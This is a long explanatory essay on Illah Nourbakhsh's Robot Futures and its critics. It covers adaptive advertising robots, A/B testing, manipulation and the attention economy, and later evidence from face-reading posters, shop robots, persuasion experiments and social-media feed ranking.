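# Illah Nourbakhsh on persuasive robots, advertising and the attention economy in Robot Futures

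## What Robot Futures argued in 2013: advertising that watches and adapts

In *Robot Futures* (MIT Press, 2013), a short book for general readers, the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh imagined how cheap, capable robots might change everyday life. The first chapter is about advertising. Companies on the web had learned to track each visitor, try different messages and keep whatever sold best. Nourbakhsh expected them to do the same in streets, shops and car parks once machines there could watch people and respond to them.

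Nourbakhsh has taught at Carnegie Mellon University since 1997 and led the robotics group at NASA's Ames Research Center while on leave in 2004. His faculty page, *Illah Nourbakhsh*, lists him as a director of the CREATE Lab, which develops robotic technology for schools and communities, and as a founder of a software company. According to his Simon & Schuster author page, *Illah Nourbakhsh*, he was also the first K&L Gates Professor of Ethics and Computational Technologies.

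*Robot Futures* (Nourbakhsh, 2013) has seven chapters, which run from the near and likely to the distant and speculative. Nourbakhsh paired short stories about possible futures with analysis of the technology that could bring each one about. In a Huffington Post essay introducing the book, he explained that he stayed close to the present because he thought talk of a far future in which robots save or enslave humanity was harmful to the near future. He expected the next few decades to bring "mediocre robots with questionable intentions" and many years of getting them wrong.

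### What Nourbakhsh meant by a robot

Nourbakhsh's argument about advertising depends on a definition of robots broad enough to include a billboard. In a passage quoted in *Bot Like Me*, Horning's (2013) review for the Los Angeles Review of Books, Nourbakhsh wrote that modern robotics is about how anything can "perceive the world, make sense of its surroundings" and then act to change it. These three abilities are perception, cognition and action, and a machine may have a great deal of one and very little of another. By cognition he meant the capacity to reason and decide what to do next.

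A printed poster fails this test because it perceives nothing. A poster with a camera, software that estimates the viewer's age, and a screen that changes its picture accordingly would pass, even without arms, wheels or a face. The definition is broad enough that a thermostat arguably meets it, and Horning wondered whether a garage-door opener or a networked sensor should count as well. Thomas Allison, a US Air Force officer who reviewed *Robot Futures* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, noted that Nourbakhsh extended the idea to smartphones, which sense what their owners are doing and fetch relevant information from the internet.

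These devices all connect physical events to online data. Nourbakhsh called robots the "living glue between our physical world and the digital universe". A company that already has a profile of a customer can use such a device to act on that profile while the customer is standing in front of a shelf.

### The feedback loop in "New Mediocracy"

The first chapter, "New Mediocracy", describes a feedback loop of observing a person, trying a message, recording the response and adjusting the next message. Reviewers covered most of these steps, and other writers of the time described the equipment.

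The cycle begins with a camera in or near a display. Such cameras predate the book. Stanford CIS (2008), the blog of a Stanford centre for internet law, discussed billboards whose software detects that somebody is standing in front of them, then measures features such as cheekbone height and the distance from nose to chin.

The software uses those measurements to infer what kind of person is looking. In 2008 the billboard companies estimated gender and age, and said they were not yet using race but could and soon would. *One-Way-Mirror Society*, a World Privacy Forum report on customer tracking, describes a more elaborate version that compares at least 80 facial characteristics and classifies the person by age bracket, gender and ethnicity. Companies in that business next aimed to read shoppers' expressions to record how they felt about what they saw in the store.

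The display then shows a message chosen for that person. The book's publisher calls the machines that do this "adbots" in its catalogue text, carried by Penguin Random House. Ars Technica's *Robot Futures examines societal implications of revolutions in tech*, the most detailed summary of the chapter, describes advertisements that adapt to the viewer's demographic group and keep watching to see how the viewer reacts. The book mentions *Minority Report*, the 2002 film in which advertisements recognise passers-by and address them by name.

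The system would record the customer's reaction, including any purchase. A chain of shops would collect more of this data than its staff could interpret, so central software would interpret it and run the displays. The Ars Technica reviewer called this software "a sort of marketing AI". It would choose the message for each new customer using the data from all earlier ones. Nourbakhsh called the whole process "interaction tuning". In Allison's summary, it extends the data mining that companies do on web pages to every interaction between a company and an individual, so that the company can experiment to find out what brings in the most revenue.

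One of Nourbakhsh's examples, a system for fast-food drive-throughs, was already being tested when he wrote. It recognised individual customers' cars and recorded what each customer had bought. When a regular turned into the car park, the system could send the expected order to the kitchen before anybody had spoken. The customer gets faster service and the restaurant wastes less food. A review on the blog Books in Heat, also titled *Robot Futures* (2013), describes a different inference, in which the make of the car predicts what its driver will like. The difference matters to the driver because a guess based on the make needs no purchase history and so works on a stranger's first visit.

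The same reviewer understood the book to say that online marketers were already setting different prices for the same product for different customers. A screen that can tell customers apart could do this on a shop shelf, where a paper price tag shows everyone the same price. A shopper who sees only one price can't easily tell what the last person paid.

### How an A/B test works

The loop improves its messages by experiment. The standard experiment in web marketing is the A/B test, in which marketers show two versions of something to randomly chosen groups and keep the version that gets the better response.

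An invented example shows the arithmetic. A café has a digital sign, and each time somebody walks up, the software picks version A or version B at random. Over several weeks 10,000 people pass each version. Of those who pass version A, 200 buy a coffee, which is 2.0%. Of those who pass version B, 250 do, which is 2.5%. Some gap would appear by luck even if the two signs were equally good, so the café needs to know how large a gap luck usually produces. The standard error of the difference measures that:

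√(0.020 × 0.980 / 10,000 + 0.025 × 0.975 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0021

That is 0.21 percentage points. The observed gap of 0.5 points is about 2.4 times as large. If the signs were equally good, a gap that large in either direction would turn up in fewer than one test in fifty. The café could therefore reasonably switch to version B.

The random choice is essential. If the café had shown version A in the mornings and version B in the evenings, it could not have separated the effect of the sign from the difference between morning and evening customers. The café also needs enough passers-by. With 1,000 for each version and the same percentages, the gap would be only about 0.75 standard errors, too small to distinguish from luck. To learn which sign works best on students or on people over sixty, the café would need even more data, because each group needs its own test.

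This is why pooling the results centrally matters so much. One café needs weeks to observe 20,000 people, while a chain with a thousand signs needs only twenty people at each. Small businesses can run the same experiment, but the company with the most screens gets its answers first and can ask much finer questions.

All this was routine on the web by 2013. The best-known case is Google's test of 41 shades of blue, which the cover of *Robot Futures* alludes to. Ars Technica's reviewer saw the attraction as being able to try things and choose based on the data, without relying much on judgement. A company can pick the shade that does best without knowing why it did better than the others.

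### What cameras add to clicks and loyalty cards

Shops had already tried to collect this kind of data, chiefly through loyalty cards. A card links purchases to a customer only if the customer joins the scheme and presents the card at the till, and it doesn't record products the customer picked up and put back. Web tracking does record which pages a visitor opened and left without buying, but it only covers what people do on a screen. A camera in a shop can record where people looked, how long they stood there and what expression they had when they saw the price, even if they never agreed to take part.

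In *A Robot Invasion Is Near*, an essay for The Wall Street Journal, Nourbakhsh (2014) illustrated this with a family looking for a home in 2035. A robot estate agent shows the visitor round an apartment while the owners take part remotely from Florida. The robot projects the visitor's own furniture into each room, along with some table lamps that are for sale. The lamps look familiar because the visitor glanced at them in a digital storefront the week before. An advertising system evidently tracked the visitor's gaze. Images of the lamps have kept appearing since then, and the visitor ends up buying one after turning down the apartment.

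That sale followed a glance, without a click or a search. Glances are partly involuntary, and people do not usually think of them as giving a company information. Nourbakhsh wrote that search history already shaped the results people saw online, and predicted that by 2035 their speech, gaze and body language would shape marketing in the same way. In an interview about the book, he described street robots that would recognise people's faces and so know everything about them. CBS News' *CMU Robotics Professor Warns Of Growing Technology* reports that he regarded the behaviour that companies record and resell as a form of unpaid labour.

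Others had already seen where advertising was heading. In 2008 the Stanford blog disputed the claim that camera billboards were harmless because they were anonymous. It objected that vendors were bringing tailored content, tracking and analytics into physical space, and it called, half in jest, for an ad blocker that worked on the street. Nourbakhsh added that the display also experiments on the people it watches, and that central software carries the results from one place to the next.

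### Remote control, persuasion and manipulation

In his Huffington Post essay, Nourbakhsh summed up "New Mediocracy" by writing that data mining and computer vision would eventually "remote-control the shopper, consumer and voter". Horning quotes a similar phrase from the book, "a new form of human remote control". It describes a world in which recommendation engines, the software that suggests products on shopping sites, are as common in physical places as they are online.

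The phrase implies much more control than the mechanism provides. In the invented café test, the better sign raised sales by a quarter, but 9,750 of the 10,000 people who passed it still bought nothing. A company can quite reliably influence a crowd's total sales while having almost no control over any one person in it. For remote control of individuals, the gains would have to keep accumulating as the software collected more data about each person, and Nourbakhsh had no measurements showing that they would. Horning describes the forecast as an extrapolation from existing technology and successful laboratory experiments, which is fair support for the claim that companies could build the loop but much weaker support for a claim about how strongly people would respond.

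Nourbakhsh thought that political campaigns were sure to adopt these tools. Like shops, campaigns want to find the message that works, but they can't see how someone votes the way a shop can see what someone buys. They would have to tune their messages using donations, sign-ups or facial expressions, and hope that these correlate with votes.

Persuasion in the broad sense means changing what someone believes or does, by any means. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) use the word more narrowly, for offering people reasons they can evaluate. Coercion, in their account, restricts a person's options until only one is sensible. People usually know when they are being coerced or persuaded in this narrow sense. Manipulation means intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence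 is covert when the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it.

Some of those weaknesses are common to nearly everyone, such as the tendency to judge a price against the first figure seen or to follow what others have chosen. Others are specific to one person at a particular time. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which said the company could work out when teenagers felt stressed or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements, but did not deny that it could.

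Much of what an adbot does is innocent by this standard. A sign that announces a lower price on umbrellas when it rains gives passers-by a reason to buy one, and they can see what it is. But a sign manipulates its viewers if it detects exhaustion in their faces and switches to expensive comfort food because records show that tired people don't compare prices. An A/B test measures only whether people buy, so an adbot that relies on one will keep a message that exploits them as readily as one that informs them.

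Susser and colleagues' definition requires intent, but in a fully automatic loop perhaps nobody intended to manipulate anyone. The company asked for higher sales, and through trial and error the software came to advertise comfort food to tired people. A firm that sets up such a search without checking what it finds is arguably responsible for the result. Still, this can happen without anyone at the firm forming the plan that the word "manipulation" usually implies, or being able to say afterwards which weakness the message exploited.

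### Attention, telepresence and robot smog

A display that tries to sell something must first be noticed, and it competes for notice with everything else in view. This competition is commonly called the attention economy, a market in which firms compete for people's limited attention and sell it to advertisers. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who pointed out in 1971 that information consumes its recipients' attention, so an abundance of information makes attention scarce. Two other chapters of *Robot Futures* also deal with attention, though advertising is not the main subject of either.

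"Attention Dilution Disorder" is about telepresence, the use of a remote machine to see, speak and act somewhere else. Operating such a machine by hand is laborious, so someone steering a snake-like robot through the rubble of a collapsed building would rather choose a direction and let software control the robot's movements. Nourbakhsh applied this division of labour to social life, imagining a man who holds three conversations in different parts of the world at once. Software handles the pleasantries and scheduling and alerts him only when he is needed. Each person he is talking to gets only part of his attention, and may not know how little. The man divides his attention this way for convenience, with no advertiser involved.

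"Robot Smog" is about machines that individuals build. *When DIY Robots Invade*, an article adapted from the book, begins with Rufus Terrill, an Atlanta bar owner who wanted to drive loiterers away from his premises. Terrill mounted a meat smoker on a three-wheeled electric scooter, added a loudspeaker, a spotlight and a water cannon, and called the result BumBot. Nourbakhsh saw two trends behind it. Parts had become cheap and simple enough for an amateur to assemble in a weekend, and people in a culture that celebrates home-made inventions were inclined to overlook what this one was for. He expected millions of people to build their own robots, with different purposes and different ideas of what is acceptable.

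Nourbakhsh compared robots to the web of the late 1990s, when easy design tools filled it with flapping butterflies and blinking text. Anyone who disliked a loud website could leave the desk, but they may have to physically remove a neighbour's robot from their vegetable garden.

In the book, the robot smog comes from hobbyists and the targeted advertising comes from companies. Nourbakhsh combined the two in a 2014 Wall Street Journal essay, where people suffer "robot smog" because every marketing robot is always trying to get their attention and has a record of their tastes and past purchases. He wrote that the same machines would meet people's needs so smoothly that customers would feel like powerful puppet-masters.

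## Corporate power over individuals: Nourbakhsh's case, his remedies and his critics

Nourbakhsh made three claims about the power that adbots and similar machines give companies. First, companies know far more about people than people know about the companies' machines. Second, companies collect and resell people's everyday behaviour, which he regards as unpaid work. Third, companies decide what the machines try to achieve. Someone could accept one of these claims without the others. For example, they could deny that glancing at a table lamp is work but still worry about a system that uses the glance to make a sale.

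### Knowledge, unpaid work and goals

In a passage that Horning quotes, Nourbakhsh imagined a legion of robots that know far more about a person than the person can know about any of them. He suggested that an "unyielding optimist" might feel like a movie star. Horning replied that people now get all the stress of fame but little of the money.

A chain that owns a thousand displays knows the purpose of each message and how earlier customers responded to it, while the customer sees one message, once. As Horning points out, people usually can't program the sensors that monitor them or look inside the networks behind those sensors. At best they can adjust the settings on their own devices, but not those of a billboard they walk past.

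Nourbakhsh explained on KDKA, a Pittsburgh radio station, how people work without pay. CBS News quotes him as saying that the music people choose, the way they drive and "where we look with our eyeballs" are labour that somebody collects, processes and resells. His example was Pandora, a music-streaming service whose listeners mark the songs they like. This adds to the company's value when it sells shares to the public, and its chief executive makes money from the listeners' work.

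The exchange is less one-sided than that. A listener who marks a song gets better-chosen music in return, and one person's marks are worth very little until Pandora pools them with everyone else's, which it does at its own expense. But this reply is much weaker for cameras in the street, because someone who walks past a display may get nothing in return for a glance and never agreed to supply it.

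Horning quotes Nourbakhsh's summary of what goes wrong in his scenarios, which is that institutions benefit but their goals "never align perfectly with those of society as a whole". A shop might set its displays to raise today's sales, bring customers back next month or keep complaints down, and the same cameras and software would produce different messages for each goal. The people in front of the display have no say in which goal the shop chooses and usually can't find out. Even a company that published all its data and paid people for it could still run the display for its own ends.

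### Informed people and free choices

In 2015 Nourbakhsh extended these worries to society as a whole in "The Coming Robot Dystopia", an essay in the July/August issue of *Foreign Affairs*. He began with the factory robots of the late twentieth century, which worked behind fences and had little contact with people. Robots had since moved into shared spaces, where their behavior toward people depended largely on how much their makers knew or cared about ethics and privacy.

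Nourbakhsh argued that capitalism and democracy both assume that if informed people choose rationally and freely, their choices will add up to the best result for society. People therefore need access to information and the power to choose, and machines that gather data about behaviour threaten both. In an ordinary sale, the customer pays for goods. The provider of a free digital service instead makes its money from information about its users, often without their knowledge, so they don't see the whole deal.

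Nourbakhsh expected this to become more invasive as the machines moved into physical space, giving the example of an interactive billboard. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere were developing pupil tracking that could follow the gaze of passers-by from metres away. The billboards would also read people's moods from their faces, run continual tests like the book's adbots, and build a history of how each advertisement affected every subcategory of consumer. He returned to *Minority Report*, whose personalised advertisements disturbed him because they suggested that machines could become so good at prompting people that people would be the ones acting automatically.

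The argument moves too quickly from companies collecting data to consumers losing information. A company can learn more about its customers without leaving them knowing less, and the same technology can help them. The law professor Ryan Calo gives the example of a shopper who scans a bar code with a phone and immediately gets price comparisons and reviews. In *Digital Market Manipulation*, Calo (2014) accepts that such tools can help consumers protect themselves. The threat to information is clearest when a company also controls what each person sees, as it would with a shelf that shows different shoppers different prices. The threat to choice depends on how strongly people respond to the messages, and Nourbakhsh still had no figures for that.

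### Remedies for engineers

Nourbakhsh wanted change to begin with the people who build robots. Civil engineers have to study ethics because a badly designed bridge can hurt the public. Hardly any American robotics degree had this requirement in 2015. He called for every student in the computer science departments that sponsor robotics to get training in ethics and some exposure to sociology.

He later taught such a course with the literary scholar Jennifer Keating. Their textbook, *AI & humanity* (Nourbakhsh and Keating, 2019), applies the methods of literary and cultural studies to artificial intelligence, with chapters on labour and on surveillance. They wrote it for a first-year seminar, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's event notice *AI and Humanity*. According to MIT Press (2020), the works they discuss include Frederick Douglass's narrative of his life, for its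 themes of literacy and agency, and Simon Head's critique of surveillance and automation in Amazon's workforce.

A course like this might lead an engineer to object to a sign that exploits tired customers, or even to turn the job down, but the employer would have the same reasons for wanting the sign and could hire someone else. Calo draws on work by the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, who argued in 1999 that competition rewards companies for exploiting customers' biases and may drive out those that refuse.

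Nourbakhsh also wanted a robot's appearance to match its abilities. He used the term "appliances" for robots that follow fixed directions and make no decisions of their own. He thought appliances should not have faces, speak like people or express feelings, so a robotic vacuum cleaner shouldn't tell its owner that it misses him. Robots that form goals and make decisions are "agents." If designers give an agent human qualities, he thought, people must be able to question it about what it knows, wants and intends to do.

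Some evidence supports the rule about appliances. Calo cites research by the design psychologist B. J. Fogg, who found that people respond to flattery from a computer much as they do to flattery from a person, and feel they should return its kindness. An appliance without a face or feelings takes away some of that pressure.

Yet the rule does little about Nourbakhsh's own billboard. A billboard with no face and no expressed feelings already complies, and it can still detect that someone is exhausted and show whatever sells best to exhausted people. One could reply that a billboard that chooses its own messages is an agent, so people should be able to question it. If a passer-by asked why it was showing a cake, a truthful answer might be that this picture has sold the most cake to people with similar faces at this time of day. A regulator could learn a lot by putting the same question to every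 sign the company owns. But a passer-by would first have to suspect something and stop to ask, and even then the answer might not help much. Calo cites studies suggesting that telling people about a manipulation doesn't necessarily reduce its effect on them.

Nourbakhsh's laboratory deals more directly with who sets the goals. His faculty page at Carnegie Mellon University describes a method that combines robotics with participatory design, in which future users help design the technology. One project helps pre-school children send messages to their parents. The laboratory's programmes have involved more than 40,000 people. Nourbakhsh told a podcast from The Heinz Endowments that his work is "fundamentally about empowerment". In a 2015 video for the World Economic Forum, *Why we need to use robots to empower people*, he called for robots that are raw materials for people to build with, and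 for putting people ahead of profits.

CBS News reports that local foundations pay for the laboratory's work and that it takes no defence funding, because Nourbakhsh doesn't want to spend his time building a killing machine that he hopes nobody will ever use. Choosing funders whose aims he shared gave him room to let communities choose their own aims. But a successful community project doesn't change the billboard on the high street, and a chain of shops has little commercial reason to ask its customers what its displays should try to achieve.

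### Horning's criticism

Horning thought the scenarios in *Robot Futures* were inconsistent about who will control robots. In the chapter on marketing, corporate machines shape what people think, while in the chapter on home-made robots, individuals hack the technology for their own purposes and nobody is in charge. Horning complained that Nourbakhsh had left each disaster "trapped in its separate snow globe", without asking whether one might weaken or cancel another. He thought the outcome would probably be uneven, with new machines following existing hierarchies. He also detected some paternalism in the book. As he read it, Nourbakhsh would rather have scientists build robots for needs that communities express through the proper institutions than let individuals build whatever they like.

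Corporate and home-made robots could exist side by side, much as Google and amateur websites did, so the two chapters don't strictly contradict each other. The objection still matters to the case about corporate power, because if millions of people can build robots, some could build devices that detect cameras or confuse an adbot. A company would then control a street less completely than the marketing chapter suggests when read alone.

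Nourbakhsh hoped that social funding, stricter engineering ethics, technology education and community-based research would put robotics on a better path. Horning's more serious objection is that each of these requires political engagement and collective action, while recent technology has often isolated people from one another. He also rejected the idea of "society as a whole" as a party with goals of its own. Shop owners want higher sales and shoppers want lower prices, and no robot design can give both everything they want. Horning expected robots to be proxies in these struggles rather than to end them.

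Robots can also give powerful people an excuse for their decisions. Nourbakhsh observed that so many people and so much software contribute to a complex robotic system that nobody is solely responsible for what it does. Horning went further and argued that people already use robots as scapegoats for decisions such as deskilling jobs or putting people under invasive surveillance. When a system produces inequality while working as intended, the people who lose out may have nobody to blame.

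Nourbakhsh did not think good engineering would be enough. A month after the review, Siegel (2013), an editor at the robotics site Robohub, quoted him warning in *MIT Technology Review* that without "explicit policy changes" robots would replace the middle class and polarise the economy. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay he complained that corporations were investing heavily in secretive robotics projects that regulators could hardly see, and called on governments to design new institutions. Horning's criticism therefore applies more to Nourbakhsh's remedies than to his view of the problem. The essay's discussion of law mostly concerns who is liable when a machine injures someone. For the billboard, Nourbakhsh did not propose limiting the data a company may collect or regulating what it may set the machine to maximise.

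### Calo on individual weakness and the law

Calo starts from a similar picture but is much more specific about the law. In his account, people increasingly deal with companies through devices that somebody else designed, such as phones and laptops, and billboards and household appliances were beginning to serve the same purpose. The company keeps a detailed record of each encounter and designs every part of it. These two points cover most of what Nourbakhsh said about knowledge and goals.

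Calo adds that the company can choose when to make its pitch. People expect a sales pitch when they walk into a shop, but someone trying not to snack has no chance to prepare for one when their phone shows an offer from the nearest doughnut shop just as their willpower is lowest. American regulators recognised a similar problem with door-to-door selling, and in 1972 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, gave buyers a cooling-off period.

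Calo also explains how a company might find weaknesses that no psychologist has described. Researchers have documented several dozen common biases, mainly by forming a hypothesis and testing it on volunteers. Software that looks for patterns in large sets of consumer data could find thousands, including some peculiar to one person, without explaining them. The company could then tailor the sales pitch, as well as the product, to each customer. For example, it could show a customer who worries about missing out that stock was running low. Nourbakhsh's billboard learns what works on each subcategory of consumer, whereas Calo expects companies to learn what works on each individual. In 2014 this was still a forecast, and he acknowledged that exploiting biases had so far brought companies only marginal gains.

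Existing law is badly suited to the practice. The FTC can act against deception, but a well-timed advertisement may contain no false statement and omit no single important fact. The FTC can also act against unfairness, but consumers could avoid this harm with some effort, and agencies and courts don't usually recognise harm of this kind.

Calo therefore suggested changing companies' incentives. Firms that experiment on consumers at scale would set up review boards, loosely modelled on the committees that approve university research on people. A board would quickly approve a study clearly meant to help customers, but would look harder at one that measured how long cinema audiences will sit through commercials before demanding a refund. Large platforms would also have to offer a version without marketing, for perhaps ten dollars a month. He recognised that few people might pay and that some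 who badly wanted privacy couldn't afford it.

A subscription wouldn't protect passers-by from a billboard, because they have no account to upgrade. A review board could examine the billboard's experiments before they began, but Calo would staff it with the company's own employees, who have an obvious interest in approving them. Courts might strike down stricter rules. Calo argued that the US Constitution doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, and that hidden targeting is misleading by design. In a published response, Vladeck agreed with most of his thesis but feared that some of the limits on speech would fail under the First Amendment. He also thought regulators could already deal with some of the worst abuses.

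### Zuboff on the business behind the machine

Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School, traces the problem to a way of making money that she calls surveillance capitalism. In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, Zuboff (2019) begins with Google, which at first used records of people's searches only to improve its search engine. Under pressure from investors in 2001, it began using them to match advertisements to users as well. Zuboff uses the term "behavioural surplus" for the data a company collects beyond what it needs to improve its service. The company uses this surplus to predict people's behaviour and sells the predictions to other businesses. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

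In the Pandora example, a listener's marks return value to the listener when they improve that listener's own music, and become surplus when the company uses them to sell advertising. Zuboff sees users as something closer to a natural resource, not as unpaid workers. In her account, a company extracts raw material from their private experience. Users might therefore reasonably want the extraction to stop, rather than ask for wages as workers can.

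Zuboff agrees with Nourbakhsh about the gap in knowledge. She also expects companies to move from observing people to influencing them, because the surest way to predict behaviour is to shape it. She describes a progression from A/B tests of web pages to Facebook's experiments on users' emotions. Her closest example to the adbot is *Pokémon Go*, a phone game played in real streets, which steered players towards restaurants and shops that had paid for the visits.

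She sometimes describes this influence as nearly certain to work, but her own evidence supports a weaker claim. She quotes the chief data scientist of a drugstore chain, who said the technology can make people do things, "even if it's just five percent of people". Influencing five per cent of a national chain's customers could be worth a lot of money, but at that rate the technology doesn't affect most of them.

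Zuboff calls technology the puppet and economics the puppet master. On that view, rules about robots' faces regulate the technology but not the business behind it. She wants people to act collectively and use the law to restrain or even ban that business, as Americans once used their power as workers and customers against the abuses of industrial capitalism. She expects this to be harder now, because the companies depend less on the public. General Motors employed 735,000 people when its market value peaked in 1965. By 2016 Google and Facebook were each worth more than that peak, yet Google had never employed more than 75,000 people or Facebook more than 18,000. Their paying customers were advertisers, so users had no purchases to withhold. People would have more leverage over the businesses that use many adbots, since a restaurant whose drive-through sign studies its regulars still needs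 them to buy lunch.

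## What was built and measured: billboards, shop robots and recommender systems, 2014 to 2026

Two years after *Robot Futures*, an advertising agency put up an experimental poster in London that monitored passers-by's reactions and changed its design in response. Shop robots spread more slowly than their makers had hoped. The cycle of observing, testing and adjusting spread much faster on phones, where software selects which posts, videos and advertisements each person sees.

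### A poster that read faces

In July 2015 M&C Saatchi installed its poster at a bus shelter on Oxford Street, with a second trial at Clapham Common in August. It advertised an invented coffee brand called Bahio. According to the announcement from Bauer Media Outdoor (2015), one of the partners, the software treated the wording, layout, font and picture as "genes". It dropped those that drew no reaction, combined the successful ones into new advertisements, and changed a few at random so that new versions kept appearing. This method, a genetic algorithm, can search many more combinations than an A/B test of two finished posters.

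The poster did less than the billboards Nourbakhsh imagined. It did not identify viewers, and its makers said they stored no images (The Conversation, 2015). It improved one design for the whole crowd. It measured glances and expressions rather than purchases, and the coffee it advertised was not for sale. In *Rise of the machines* (Joseph, 2015), M&C Saatchi's chief innovation officer said the agency had not yet taken the experiment to any client.

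Facial expressions are a doubtful measure of what people feel. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not consistently enough for anyone to diagnose an emotion from a face. Barrett said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. They also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache.

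Facial expressions are more informative when averaged across viewers. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports reactions to 2,185 evocative videos in North America, Europe and Japan. The researchers could predict the average feeling about a video very accurately from viewers' combined expressions, although individuals varied widely. A billboard might therefore correctly identify which picture amuses a crowd but misclassify whether the person in front of it is sad or exhausted.

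### Robots in shops

SoftBank launched Pepper, a chest-high humanoid robot meant to serve customers, in 2014. Nussey reported in *SoftBank shrinks robotics business, stops Pepper production* that the company built only 27,000 and stopped production in 2020. Nussey's sources said Pepper's limited functions and unreliability had hurt sales. The American hardware chain Lowe's also ended a trial of robots that answered customers' questions. The director of productions at Lowe's lab told Pasquarelli, in *Remember the age of robots taking over?*, that the robots were good at routine jobs such as checking prices but not at answering many of customers' how-to questions.

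By 2026 the most ambitious trials were in China. In late September the cookware maker Aishida placed 100 humanoid robots in 100 shops. Xinhua's *Humanoid robots as your new cookware shopping buddy* (2026) describes how they greeted shoppers and recommended pans to suit their needs. The shops took about 2.23 million yuan in three days, and their sales rose by an average of 39%, according to 星島頭條's *AI人形機械人賣鑊* (2026). That is roughly 7,400 yuan per shop per day. But Aishida launched a trade-in campaign in the same shops at the same time and livestreamed the robots from some of them. Without similar shops that had the campaign but no robot, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the robots.

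Aishida's chairman, Chen Helin, told 中华网 in *一口锅与一台机器人的相遇* (2026) that the data the robots accumulated while selling pans mattered most. The company plans to spend six months to a year using the data to refine a model for retail, which is close to the central software in Nourbakhsh's first chapter. *Humanoider Roboter „beginnt seinen Job“ als Ladenangestellter in Shanghai* (陈, 2026) reports on a robot-run convenience store whose operator's chief scientist said the robot uses the data it collects to help decide what to stock and what to charge.

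Robots still struggle with ordinary shop work. In November 2026 the manufacturer AGIBOT ran six robots in a Shanghai shop for 24 hours, and two failed the company's assessment. Łysoń (2026), in *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu*, noted that AGIBOT did not give full figures on how often people had to step in. The Chinese chain Hongqi had abandoned its robotic sales system in July because further investment did not make economic sense.

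### How well robots persuade

Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, tested whether a robot persuades people better as a boss or as an equal. They randomly assigned 32 people either to a session that the robot Pepper ran alone or to one run by a human experimenter, who introduced Pepper as a helper. Participants answered hard memory and attention questions, heard Pepper's suggestion and then gave a final answer.

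The helper was more persuasive. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* gives its success rate as about 60%, compared with about 25% among men and 45% among women when Pepper was in charge. Each group had only 16 people, so the difference between men and women depends on very few participants. The questions were hard enough that taking advice made sense, so the result is weak evidence of whether a robot could sell people something they didn't want.

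The same researchers had earlier asked 200 people to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar while two robots offered competing estimates. U of T Engineering reported that one of the most effective approaches was for a robot to say it would be happy if the person used its guess. In a later experiment, described in *Investigating Strategies for Robot Persuasion in Social Human–Robot Interaction* (Saunderson and Nejat, 2022), this emotional appeal worked better than a logical one. Saunderson told Popular Science that the appeal worked even though participants knew the robot had no such feelings. That supports Nourbakhsh's rule that simple machines shouldn't pretend to have feelings.

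Results from real shops are weaker. In *Influence of collaborative customer service by service robots and clerks*, Okafuji, Song and colleagues (2022) put a small talking robot in each of two Japanese bakeries for about two weeks. Hidden human operators spoke through the robots, so they could converse better than most robots of the time. In one bakery, the recommended breads made up 15.5% of sales with the robot off and 14.5% with it on, a difference that could easily be luck. In the other, where the staff chatted with the robot and repeated its recommendations, the share rose from 7.1% to 8.6%. But the robots ran only from 10 am to 2 pm and 3 pm to 5 pm, and the researchers could not rule out that customers bought different bread at those times.

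In *Robots can be companions, caregivers, collaborators — and social influencers* (2021), Saunderson argued that persuasive technology is valuable for its scale. He thought the real danger was that robots could become tools of mass influence for whoever controls them. Social media companies already had that scale without building robots.

### How a feed ranks what people see

A recommender system predicts how a user will respond to many items and orders them accordingly. It first collects posts the user might see, from accounts they follow and often from strangers. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour estimates the probability of each response, such as a like or a comment. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen and adds the results:

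score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment)

In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 5. The system predicts a 10% chance that the user will like item A and a 1% chance that they will comment on it. For item B, both chances are 4%.

- Item A scores 1 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15.
- Item B scores 1 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.24.

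The feed shows B first, although the user is two and a half times as likely to like A. If a comment's weight were below 2, the same user would see A first. An argument usually attracts more comments than a pleasant photograph, so a high weight on comments can favour arguments even if nobody at the company wants them.

Real systems predict many more responses. When Twitter published its ranking code in 2023, the documentation listed weights of 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report to moderators. Most services keep their weights secret.

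The imagined billboard tailors its own message to sell something to the person looking at it, whereas a feed chooses among existing posts, and the company sells the attention they hold to advertisers. The feed has better data because it can observe the same logged-in person hundreds of times a day. A billboard may detect someone only once and have no record of whether they bought anything.

### Experiments on feeds

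Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared what Twitter's ranking selected with what its users wanted. In February 2023 they collected the posts that the ranking put at the top of 806 users' feeds and the posts that would have appeared in chronological order. The users rated posts from both sets, and the researchers did not have to change what Twitter showed them. Among the political posts, 62% of those the ranking chose expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% of those in the chronological feed.

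Users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking chose, so engagement (measured responses such as clicks and comments) is an unreliable guide to what people want to see. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced the anger, but it may also have shown people fewer posts from the other side.

Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested whether the order of posts changes how people feel. They recruited 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. For ten days it moved these posts down some people's feeds and up others', while control groups kept the usual order. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about two points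 warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder.

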